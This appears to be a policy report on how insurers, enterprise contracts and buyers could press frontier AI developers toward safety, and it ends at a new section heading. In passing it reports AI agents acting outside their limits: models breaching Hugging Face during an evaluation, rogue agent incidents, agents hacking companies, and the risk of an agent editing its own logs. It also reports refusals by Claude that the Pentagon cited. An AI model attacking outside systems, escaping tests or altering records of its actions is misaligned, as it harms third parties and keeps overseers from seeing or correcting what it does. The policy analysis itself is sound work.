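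AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, meant to give insurers a common test. It was written with input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, and covers areas such as security, safety and accountability. Independent auditors check whether an agent meets the standard, and insurers write policies based on the results. A software company could therefore use one audit both to reassure its customers and to get insurance. Insurers would have to pay claims if the standard missed a common fault, so they have a reason to ask for stricter tests.

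The audit applies to an agent that a company sells or uses, so it could miss conduct during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face. An insurer could extend its conditions to a developer's training and testing, but only if the developer wanted the insurance.

Large developers may not want insurance enough to accept an insurer's conditions, especially if they can pay large claims in cash. OpenAI reportedly has cover of only about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, partly from its own funds, according to Semafor.

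Insurance provides far more leverage when a business cannot operate without it. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major ports required this insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply. Frontier developers do not need liability insurance to train or release a model. Lenders may insist on insurance for a data centre, but that covers damage to the building and its equipment. S&P Global expects insurers to lack the capacity to cover the largest sites fully, because each could be worth $20 billion to $30 billion.

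### Why catastrophes are so hard to insure

Insurers rely on most of their customers avoiding disaster in any given year. But businesses that use the same AI model may all suffer from the same fault on the same day. In the invented example below, an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in any given year.

| | Businesses fail separately | One fault hits every business |
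|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $31 million | $995 million |
| Loss in a 1-in-100 year | About $180 million | $10 billion |

The insurer can pay nearly every claim from a reserve of $180 million if the businesses fail separately, but it needs $10 billion if they fail together. Suppose the investors who supply that reserve want an extra 8% a year for the risk of losing it. If the businesses fail together, premiums would have to cover that $800 million plus the average loss of $100 million, or about $900 million a year, compared with about $114 million if they fail separately. Most customers would refuse to pay nine times their average loss.

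A catastrophe at a frontier developer would be even harder to price. Insurers have no similar past events from which to estimate its probability, and nobody knows how large the loss could be. According to CSIS, both problems make generative AI fail tests of insurability outright, as does insurers' lack of information about their customers' systems. The developer also has little reason to buy enough cover, because it cannot pay out more than it owns, however much harm it causes.

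Investors could take on part of the risk. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pay a high interest rate but let the issuer keep the investors' money if a specified disaster happens. The contract would need to define precisely which AI disasters trigger the payout, and investors would still want to know how likely those disasters are.

CSIS recommends that the government cover losses that private insurers cannot, in a scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Operators of American nuclear reactors must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion, which gives each a financial reason to care about safety at the others. A similar pool might give Google a reason to worry about xAI's testing, but the cost would be split among a handful of AI developers rather than the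 owners of more than 90 reactors. If the government then covered everything above the pool without charging for it or setting safety conditions, taxpayers would carry the worst risk and developers would have no new reason to reduce it.

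## What can an enterprise buyer write into an AI contract?

A business that buys access to an AI model can put safety conditions in the contract, much as a lender puts conditions in a loan agreement. It has its own reasons to want them, because a model failure could injure its patients or lose its customers' money. Whether anyone asks for them depends a lot on how the business buys access.

### From request to renewal

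Suppose a hospital group wants a model that summarises patients' records and drafts letters. Its technology chief decides what the model must do, and its procurement department lists those requirements in a request for proposals and asks sellers for prices. The group can probably obtain safety conditions most easily at this stage, while several sellers are competing for the contract. It could announce, for example, that it will consider only models that an outside organisation has tested on medical tasks.

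The security chief then examines the remaining sellers, usually with a questionnaire and auditors' reports, and can often block a purchase. She could ask whether any of the developer's AI agents escaped from a test environment in the past year. Meanwhile, the technology chief tries the models on the hospital's own cases and should record exactly which version passed.

Next, lawyers negotiate promises, remedies and limits on liability, while procurement negotiates the price. A safety condition can easily disappear at this stage. If a developer offers 5% off a $12 million contract when the hospital accepts its standard terms, procurement can report a $600,000 saving, but nobody can identify the accident that a deleted clause would have prevented. To guard against this, the hospital could require the security chief's written consent before anyone drops a safety clause.

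Once staff are using the model, someone has to read the developer's notices and check new test reports. The hospital can bargain again at renewal if it starts early. Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, customers who don't want to renew must give at least 30 days' notice, but a hospital would need much longer than that to find and test another model.

Many purchases skip most of these steps. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), of the venture firm Menlo Ventures, estimate in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that 27% of companies' spending on AI applications starts with individual users, compared with 7% for other software. The figure may be close to 40% if it includes tools that employees buy on their own credit cards. An employee who clicks "I agree" accepts the standard terms. The researchers also found that 47% of the AI deals companies explored went into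 use, compared with 25% for traditional software. They think AI is useful enough that companies cut normal procurement short, which would leave lawyers less time to negotiate.

### What could the contract say?

Six clauses would cover most of what the hospital group might want. The deadlines here are invented.

| Clause | What triggers it | How the hospital checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test results | Signing, and each new version of the model | The evaluator sends its report straight to the hospital | The hospital may refuse the new version |
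| Notice of model changes | Any planned change to the model or its safeguards | It runs the same test cases every week | 90 more days on the old version, or exit |
| Incident notice and evidence | A security breach, or an agent acting outside its limits | It receives logs and a written account of the cause within a week | Lower fees if notice is late, exit if the developer hid the incident |
| Correction deadline | A report of a serious fault | The evaluator repeats the failed test | Lower fees until the developer fixes the fault, exit after 60 days |
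| Right to suspend | A serious incident or a missed deadline | It makes the decision itself and gives written reasons | Use stops, and so do minimum payments |
| Warranty that the developer follows its safety framework | A breach of the dated copy attached to the contract | An executive signs a yearly statement, and an outside auditor tests it | Exit without further payment, and a refund of prepaid fees |

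The test results must cover the hospital's own use, since a model that writes excellent software may still confuse two drugs. The agent must also be unable to change the logs. Observer's opinion article on AI contracts draws a comparison with Nick Leeson, who ran the British bank Barings' trading in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded his trades. He concealed losses of about £827 million, which brought down the bank in 1995. If an agent could edit the only record of its actions, the hospital would be as poorly informed as Barings was.

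Deadlines for fixing faults are harder to set for models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code, but retraining a model may not remove an unwanted behavior and could introduce another. The contract should therefore let the developer meet the deadline by adding a filter or switching off a feature while it looks for a lasting solution.

A developer could do all this for the hospital and still train its next model carelessly. The warranty on the safety framework is different because it covers models the hospital may never use. The incident clause can also cover the developer's own laboratory, but only if it includes accidents during training and internal tests. These two clauses are the most important for anyone worried about a catastrophe, and they are the hardest to find in published contracts.

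### What do the standard terms promise?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the terms that apply unless a customer negotiates others. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to sign and that signing will not violate its corporate rules. If Anthropic skipped a test that its Responsible Scaling Policy required, a hospital buying on these terms would have no claim under that warranty. OpenAI's 2025 agreement adds a warranty that the service will work largely as its documentation describes. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such changes, a newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect in January 2026, so details may differ.

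The hospital might have an indirect claim. Anthropic also promises to comply with the laws that apply to providing its services, and California's SB 53 allows fines when a large developer violates its own framework. The hospital could argue that such a violation also breaches the contract. Anthropic could answer that the law concerns how it develops models, not how it provides services to a hospital. An arbitrator would decide, probably in private, so other customers might never learn the outcome.

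The notice clauses are narrow. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires it to tell customers about an update only if the update materially reduces what the service can do. An update that made a model more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, would not require notice. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) promises to report breaches of personal data "without undue delay". That promise would have required OpenAI to tell a customer about the attack on Hugging Face only if the attack had exposed the customer's own data.

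Suspension mostly favours the developer. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it sees a risk to its services, and accepts no liability for the consequences. Its customers can leave at any time, though, and those who pay by use can simply stop using the service. An OpenAI customer with a minimum commitment is in a weaker position, because it must pay the rest of that commitment immediately if it leaves without cause. Cause includes a serious breach that OpenAI has failed to correct. A hospital that had promised $12 million a year for three years and left without cause after one would owe $24 million. If the contract listed a violation of the safety framework as cause, the hospital could leave over such a violation and owe nothing more.

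Compensation is a poor substitute for that right to leave. Anthropic limits what it will pay to the customer's fees over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits, so a hospital that paid $12 million in that period and lost $50 million could recover at most $12 million. Anthropic promises to defend customers against outsiders' claims only over intellectual property, which would not help a hospital sued by an injured patient. And if the developer skips a test but nothing goes wrong, the hospital has no loss to claim for. The contract could fix a payment in advance, but American courts tend not to enforce a sum that punishes the developer instead of estimating the customer's loss. It would be safer for the contract to set a lower price for any model without a test report.

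Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* include a clause that makes access to some models depend on safety checks, but it binds the customer. Anthropic can designate "Covered Models", keep data about how customers use them and review it for safety, even if it had earlier agreed not to keep any. A hospital that wants such a model has to accept this. Anthropic can evidently write a safety condition that lawyers can work with, so a customer could ask for one that binds Anthropic in return.

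Large buyers can change standard terms. A version of Anthropic's terms for US government customers includes with the order a copy of the data processing addendum in force on the day the order starts. A hospital could attach the developer's safety framework in the same way, so that later revisions would not change its contract. But the version of OpenAI's agreement that a reseller filed for US government purchasing keeps the standard version's narrow duty to announce updates.

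### What does OpenAI ask of its own suppliers?

The best published model for stronger clauses is OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025). It applies to companies that sell to OpenAI and goes well beyond the standard terms OpenAI offers its own customers.

| Matter | What OpenAI requires of suppliers | What its standard terms give customers |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Notice within 48 hours, even of suspected incidents | Notice "without undue delay" of breaches of personal data |
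| Changes | Advance notice of material changes that could affect the security of its data | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality |
| Serious faults | A fix within 60 days, or an account of the remaining risk and other protections | 30 days to correct a material breach of the agreement |
| Inspection | Review of relevant records and premises, until a year after the contract ends | Review of data handling, at most once a year and at the customer's expense |
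| Test results | Security tests from software development, on request | Auditors' reports on security controls, once a year on request |

Some of these requirements govern how the supplier works before OpenAI receives anything. A supplier must think through possible attacks, review its code and test it before putting it into use, and keep the results for at least 12 months. It must also have outsiders try to break into its internal corporate network every year, even though a fault there might never affect OpenAI directly. An AI buyer could adapt this by requiring the developer to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff use it widely, and to share the results on request.

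OpenAI could reasonably object to thousands of customers inspecting its records separately, because a supplier with one large customer can open its records more easily. That objection wouldn't apply to sending every customer the same incident notice within 48 hours. The document concerns the security of OpenAI's data and services, so a buyer that copied it word for word would still learn little about model behaviour. Powerful suppliers may also have negotiated milder terms.

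### JPMorgan Chase's letter to its suppliers

In April 2025, Patrick Opet, head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). He argued that competition leads software companies to rush out new features without building in enough security. He also warned that so many businesses rely on the same few companies that one breach can spread through the economy. The bank had already cut itself off from certain compromised suppliers during the previous three years.

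The letter is about online software in general and mentions AI mainly as something that spreads the danger. For example, an AI assistant that manages calendars might have permission to read a company's email, so anyone who broke into the assistant could read it too. Opet asked suppliers to treat security as at least as important as launching products, and to provide continuous evidence that their protections work instead of relying on yearly checks. He urged other customers to reject unsafe connections until something better was available.

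*Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) reports that Opet's letter caused a stir at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity gathering. The bank's rules are better evidence of what followed. The December 2025 update to JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) requires suppliers to list the components in all their software and run a formal penetration testing programme. They must also hold regular exercises such as red teaming, whereas the earlier version called only for a process for them.

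The bank loosened other requirements. It removed explicit rules about scanning for weaknesses before systems go into service and a specific duty for suppliers to tell it about fraud and threats, although they must still report incidents that affect its data or services. None of the document's areas is specific to AI models.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the letter, because JPMorgan Chase had published another set of changes in March 2025, a month before Opet wrote, and the December update may have been routine. The document records what the bank demanded, and suppliers may have done less. It still shows that a large customer can write detailed rules for a supplier's internal work, including how the supplier investigates its own failures. Rewriting those rules to cover models instead of software would not require any new legal idea.

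### Do banks have stronger audit rights?

Banks can ask for inspections that other customers might not get, because their regulators expect them to. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required inspection rights when a bank depends on a technology supplier for a critical or important function. The contract must let the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator inspect the supplier, and must give the bank time to move to another supplier. American regulators published non-binding guidance in 2023 that advises banks to consider audit rights.

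A legal duty helps a buyer negotiate. A European bank cannot drop a term that the law requires, whereas a developer might suspect that a hospital would drop its demand for inspections if pressed. OpenAI's standard audit terms concern data handling and would probably be too narrow for a bank that used its models to approve payments.

These rules exist to keep banks running and protect their customers. An auditor could therefore ask how a developer tests changes to a model that screens payments, but might have no right to see the developer's tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons. A bank could argue that a developer that loses control of its agents is an unreliable supplier, so the audit should also cover incidents during training. It is unclear whether regulators would support this argument.

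European regulators also supervise some technology suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who is responsible when a cloud company sells the model?

Businesses often use a model through one of those cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The customer pays the cloud company and must follow its policies, while Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the platform. Anthropic normally can't see what customers type there. After an accident, the hospital would have to get the logs from Amazon and any explanation of the model's training from Anthropic.

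A safety clause in the hospital's contract with Amazon would bind only Amazon. Amazon cannot sensibly make promises about how Anthropic trains its models unless Anthropic has made the same promises to Amazon. OpenAI solves this problem with its own suppliers by requiring them to impose equally strict terms on their subcontractors. Amazon could impose such terms on Anthropic, and has far more bargaining power than a hospital, but it also profits when Anthropic grows quickly.

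The hospital could instead sign a short agreement with the developer alongside the cloud contract. This seems workable, since Anthropic (2024) has previously published separate terms for customers who bought through Google's cloud.

Enterprises also buy AI through software companies. Tully and colleagues estimate that businesses spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025 and $12.5 billion on direct access to models. Some of the application spending went to model developers, for products such as ChatGPT Enterprise. But a hospital that buys transcription software from a small company may have no contract with the model's developer, and might not be told which model the software uses.

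### Do three suppliers control the market?

A buyer has less bargaining power when it has few suppliers to choose from. Amelia Williams of the consultancy Trilateral Research writes in a June 2026 opinion article for Observer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 88% of businesses' use of large language models. She argues that this lets the three companies change prices and terms without negotiating.

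The article gives no source for the figure, but it matches the estimate by Tully and colleagues, who gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In November 2025 they asked 495 decision-makers at American companies how each company divided its AI work among models. They gave more weight to heavier users and compared the results with published financial figures. So the 88% is an estimate only of American companies' spending, about a year ago, on models they connect to their own software.

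Menlo Ventures is also an investor in Anthropic. A rival survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56%, and a16z has invested in OpenAI. In each survey, the top-ranked company was one the investor had backed. Both surveys may have been conducted honestly, since they covered different companies and measured different things. A buyer should not rely on either for exact shares, though both have the same three companies in the lead.

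Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put OpenAI's share of the market at 50% at the end of 2023 and 25% by the middle of 2025. That drop doesn't show that customers can leave easily, because the market was growing so fast that OpenAI could have lost half its share without losing any customers. On Menlo's figures, OpenAI's 27% share of the $12.5 billion that businesses spent on model access in 2025 was about $3.4 billion, twice what businesses spent on all generative AI in 2023.

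Williams thinks customers become locked in because models improve as they learn from users' data and work. That seems overstated for Anthropic's business customers, since its standard terms forbid it to train on their content. Switching is probably hard mostly because of the work the customer has to do. The hospital would have to rewrite instructions it had tuned to one model, reconnect its records system, repeat its medical tests and retrain its staff. Buyers can reduce this work by planning ahead. The coding tool Cursor, for example, works with models from several developers, so its users could try a new Claude model as soon as it came out.

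### When is a threat to leave credible?

Suppose the hospital group has two years left on its contract and learns that the developer has skipped an outside test. It estimates that this raises the chance of a serious failure, which would cost it $50 million, from 1% to 3% a year. Switching to a properly tested model at the same price would avoid an average loss of $1 million a year, or $2 million over the two years. If switching costs more than $2 million, the developer can ignore the group's threat to leave.

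Switching would cost $3 million in technical work and training. The hospital would also owe the $24 million left on its minimum commitment, unless the contract lets it leave over the missing test. It could cut the $3 million to $1 million by spending $500,000 beforehand to keep a second model connected and tested.

| Hospital's position | Cost of leaving | Average loss avoided | Is the threat credible? |
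|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum commitment still applies | $27 million | $2 million | No |
| The missing test is cause to leave | $3 million | $2 million | No |
| The missing test is cause to leave, and a second model is ready | $1 million | $2 million | Yes |

In the last case, the hospital needs both the clause and the second model. The developer stands to lose $24 million in sales if it refuses a test that might cost it $1 million, so it will probably run the test. The hospital will then have spent $500,000 to avoid an average loss of $2 million. If the developer refuses, the hospital can leave and still come out ahead by $500,000.

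The hospital could also wait until renewal, when it no longer owes any minimum payments. Williams recommends shorter contracts, which would bring renewal sooner. But they may cost more, because OpenAI can withdraw a discount if a customer lowers its commitment.

This assumes that the hospital can switch to a better developer. If the three largest developers had all skipped the same test, moving between them would not prevent any loss, so a threat to leave would not be credible, however cheap it was to switch.

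The hospital also counts only its own losses. If the same failure would cost outsiders another $200 million, moving to the tested model would avoid an average of $10 million in harm over the two years. That would justify even the $3 million move, but a hospital that considered only its own budget would stay with its current model.

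## Do customers reward safer developers in practice?

Even a hospital that considers only its own losses will pay for some kinds of safety. Developers argue that this demand makes safety good business. Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales brochure from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet era, promises customers fewer public relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. Sceptics think buyers choose the most capable model they can afford.

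The brochure gives three customer examples. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, found Claude good at avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". The banking software company nCino asked potential suppliers about trust and security early on, and thought Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic says Claude helped the delivery company DoorDash build a customer service system in half the time, partly because Claude made up fewer facts.

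Anthropic chose these examples, so we can't infer from them how many customers preferred a rival. The three companies also valued qualities that helped them directly. None mentioned whether Anthropic would delay a dangerous model or how it contained its agents during training.

Some critics think a reputation for safety does benefit developers, whether or not they deserve it. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the largest developers present themselves as the safest bet for investors and suppliers, and that this helps them keep out smaller competitors. If he is right, speeches about safety could earn a developer some of the same reward as safety tests.

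### What do buyers say they want?

The best survey evidence for the developers' claim comes from a 2024 report by Menlo Ventures, which Willison (2024) quotes. Among organisations that moved to a new model, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities.

These figures are nearly tied, and even a survey of 500 companies would have a margin of error of about four percentage points on each. Companies could also give several reasons, so the answers don't show what they would choose if the safer model cost more. And "security and safety" combines two different concerns. A bank would choose it if it worried about where its data goes or about biological weapons, but the worry about data is probably much more common.

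Less than a year later, Menlo Ventures reached a different conclusion. Based on a survey of 150 technical leaders at AI startups and large companies, it said in a press release carried by BigDATAwire (2025) that "performance dictates vendor choice". The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, because people who build AI products may care more about performance than a hospital's security chief would.

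Companies also keep buying AI they don't fully trust. Fortune (2025) describes a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems. Only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run essential processes from start to finish, but 86% said their companies planned to invest more in agents over the next two years. Distrust seems to affect which tasks companies give to agents more than how much they spend. Developers still have a reason to make agents reliable, since a company might pay more for one it trusted to approve payments.

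### What would buyers pay?

People can say in a survey that they value safety without giving up anything for it, whereas an experiment can make them spend real money. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants to talk to four AI assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least what the subscription cost to provide could buy it at that cost, and the others paid nothing and received no subscription.

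This method rewards honest bids. Suppose a subscription is worth $6 to someone. Her best bid is $6. If she bids $3 and the price turns out to be $4, she misses a bargain. If she bids $10 and the price turns out to be $8, she pays $2 more than the subscription is worth to her.

The experiment was about personalised assistants and did not address safety, but a researcher could adapt it. Participants could bid on two otherwise identical assistants, only one of which came from a developer that let outsiders test its models before release. The difference between the bids would show how much more participants would pay for that practice. Running such an experiment with businesses would be harder because several departments share the decision and a contract may be worth millions of dollars.

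Researchers can also use purchase data to estimate what buyers value. *Certified Decisions* (2025), a statistics paper whose current version uses data from August 2026, estimates how much buyers value the quality of a model's answers. It combines data from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, with Elo ratings, which come from people comparing two models' answers. A model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of these comparisons.

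The paper estimates that buyers will pay $9.24 more per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for those 100 points, with a 95% confidence interval of $5.63 to $14.53. At that rate, a company using 10 billion tokens a year would pay about $92,000 more for the better model.

No published study seems to put a similar price on safety. Such a study would be difficult partly because the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI rate companies, not individual models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead both ratings, also make some of the most capable models, so if customers pay more for Claude, a researcher would struggle to work out how much of the extra money is for safety rather than capability.

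### Who has gained business customers?

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, has published the most-cited estimates of how American businesses divide their use of AI models.

| Menlo Ventures' estimate | End of 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% | 40% |

The mid-2025 figures measure how much companies used each model, according to a note in Menlo Ventures (2025), while the end-of-year figures estimate spending. This change in method could easily explain OpenAI's small recovery in the second half of 2025.

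The rival survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, found that 78% of large companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. But it found that Anthropic had gained more ground since May 2025 than any other frontier developer. Since a firm with the opposite financial interest reports the same trend, Anthropic's growth is probably real, even if its exact share is uncertain.

Forecasts for 2026 look less reliable. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, the 100 technology chiefs in a16z's survey expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* puts Anthropic's revenue at about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's at $10 billion. These totals don't measure market share, because OpenAI's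 includes consumer subscriptions and the two companies have counted revenue differently. Large companies may also spend more with OpenAI still, since Anthropic sells to many startups too.

### Was it safety or coding?

Anthropic has the best safety ratings and has grown quickly, but its products improved at the same time, so safety may not explain the growth. Menlo Ventures dates Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Menlo also reported in 2024 that some businesses switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 when the new Claude became the strongest model available. Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's coding tool, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

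Safety and product quality also overlap. A model that follows instructions carefully is less likely to delete a customer's files and more likely to write the program the customer asked for. The nCino executive in Anthropic's brochure praised both the developer's approach to safety and the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, and in the second quarter its revenue grew by more than 140%. This is a rough test of whether customers valued the promise. If many had chosen Claude because of it, some should have left. Revenue from new coding customers could have hidden those losses, and many customers had probably never heard of the promise. Still, it seems unlikely to have been a major selling point.

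A fairer comparison would look at customers who tested Claude and a rival on their own work and found the two equally good. If most of them chose Claude and gave Anthropic's conduct as the reason, the case that customers reward safety would be much stronger.

### Did customers leave OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had caused the security breach at Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). If customers punish careless developers, some should have cancelled, paused or renegotiated their contracts in the following months.

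No customer appears to have publicly cancelled or paused an OpenAI contract because of the attack. In November, Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* described many large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. But customers often bargain at renewal, and prices were falling, so the renegotiations don't show that they were worried about safety.

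The most prominent contract to break down in this period did so because the seller decided to end it. OpenAI announced in August that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final date. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) explains that SpaceX had bought Cursor's maker, and that OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service.

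Customers could have left OpenAI without telling anyone, but its reported revenue seems to have grown very fast. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was above $40 billion. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion and that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July.

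But the two figures probably measure different things. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the measure grew by more than 70% in the third quarter.

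The quarter's actual revenue of $10 billion helps to settle which figure is more plausible.

| Annualised revenue at the end of September | Implied level at the end of June, after 70% growth | Implied revenue for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $29 billion | About $10 billion |
| $70 billion | $41 billion | About $14 billion |

Only the $50 billion figure fits. The $70 billion figure may include contracts that customers had signed but not yet begun to pay for, or it may be wrong.

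Either way, OpenAI grew quickly after the attack. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%, and it says its annualised enterprise revenue doubled. The attack did not drive away most of its customers, but it might have driven away a few. If enterprise revenue would otherwise have grown by 110%, OpenAI could have lost 5% of it because of the attack and still reported that it had doubled.

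OpenAI's annualized revenue then stopped growing in October and November, and its latest quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A delayed customer reaction could explain part of this, since OpenAI found more incidents in September and paused training for a second time, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents*.

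There are simpler explanations, though. OpenAI had cut prices sharply, and in October it released a model at half the price of two others in its range. Businesses could also switch to cheaper open models, which they can run themselves. Pinterest told investors that open models trained on its own data had cut the cost of some tasks by more than 92%, according to Ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה*.

Customers had reasons to stay even if the attack alarmed them. The attack happened during an internal evaluation, so most of them lost nothing. Switching was expensive, and it wasn't obvious which developer to switch to. Only days later, Anthropic admitted that its own agents had hacked companies, according to ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change*.

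Much of the advice to businesses was about protecting themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that many cybersecurity experts recommended treating AI agents like employees who might turn against the company. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the security company Rubrik, which argues for a monitoring product and warns that blocking agents entirely would lose the productivity they bring. A business that follows this advice becomes safer, but it pays a security company and gives OpenAI no new reason to change how it trains models.

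### The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions

In the clearest 2026 case of a large buyer using its power over a frontier developer, the buyer wanted safeguards removed. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

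When talks with Anthropic failed in February, the Pentagon could have bought another model, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. He also told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, so an aircraft maker that used Claude only in its accounts department would have had to give it up or risk its military work. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

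The Pentagon struggled to follow its own order and kept using Claude in the war with Iran because the model was deeply embedded in military systems, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. By June it was testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports. The Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

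Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Decision | The label was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon had "ample support" for the label |
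| What the Pentagon may do | Stop buying Claude, but not make contractors end unrelated business with Anthropic | Remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their military work |

The California judge, Rita Lin, had already written in March that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly concludes from her final ruling that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but that the government may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing to change them.

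The Washington court split two to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority: Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had complained that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a battle.

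This complicates the claim that businesses want controllable models. The Pentagon also wanted a controllable model, but it wanted to hold that control itself, and Anthropic's safeguards left some of it with Anthropic. A model's refusal of dangerous requests might reassure a hospital but seem like a fault to an army.

Losing the $200 million contract itself cost Anthropic little, since the company earned almost that much each day in the third quarter. Pressure on other customers was the greater threat. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation, but no court has confirmed this. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the Pentagon applied the label, so new sales far outweighed any loss of customers.

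Anthropic also kept both restrictions on use, even though the buyer that wanted them changed was one of the world's largest and had legal powers that no private company has. A hospital or bank that wanted a developer to become more careful would have much less power.

A developer that depended more on government contracts might have given in. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials similarly warned in an October court filing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if the Pentagon may blacklist it for any safeguard it dislikes.

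The officials were supporting Anthropic's request for the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

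For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of military work, but the September ruling does not stop other federal agencies from buying it. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he describes are much broader than the two restrictions at the centre of the court cases.

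## Can investors or buyers act together?

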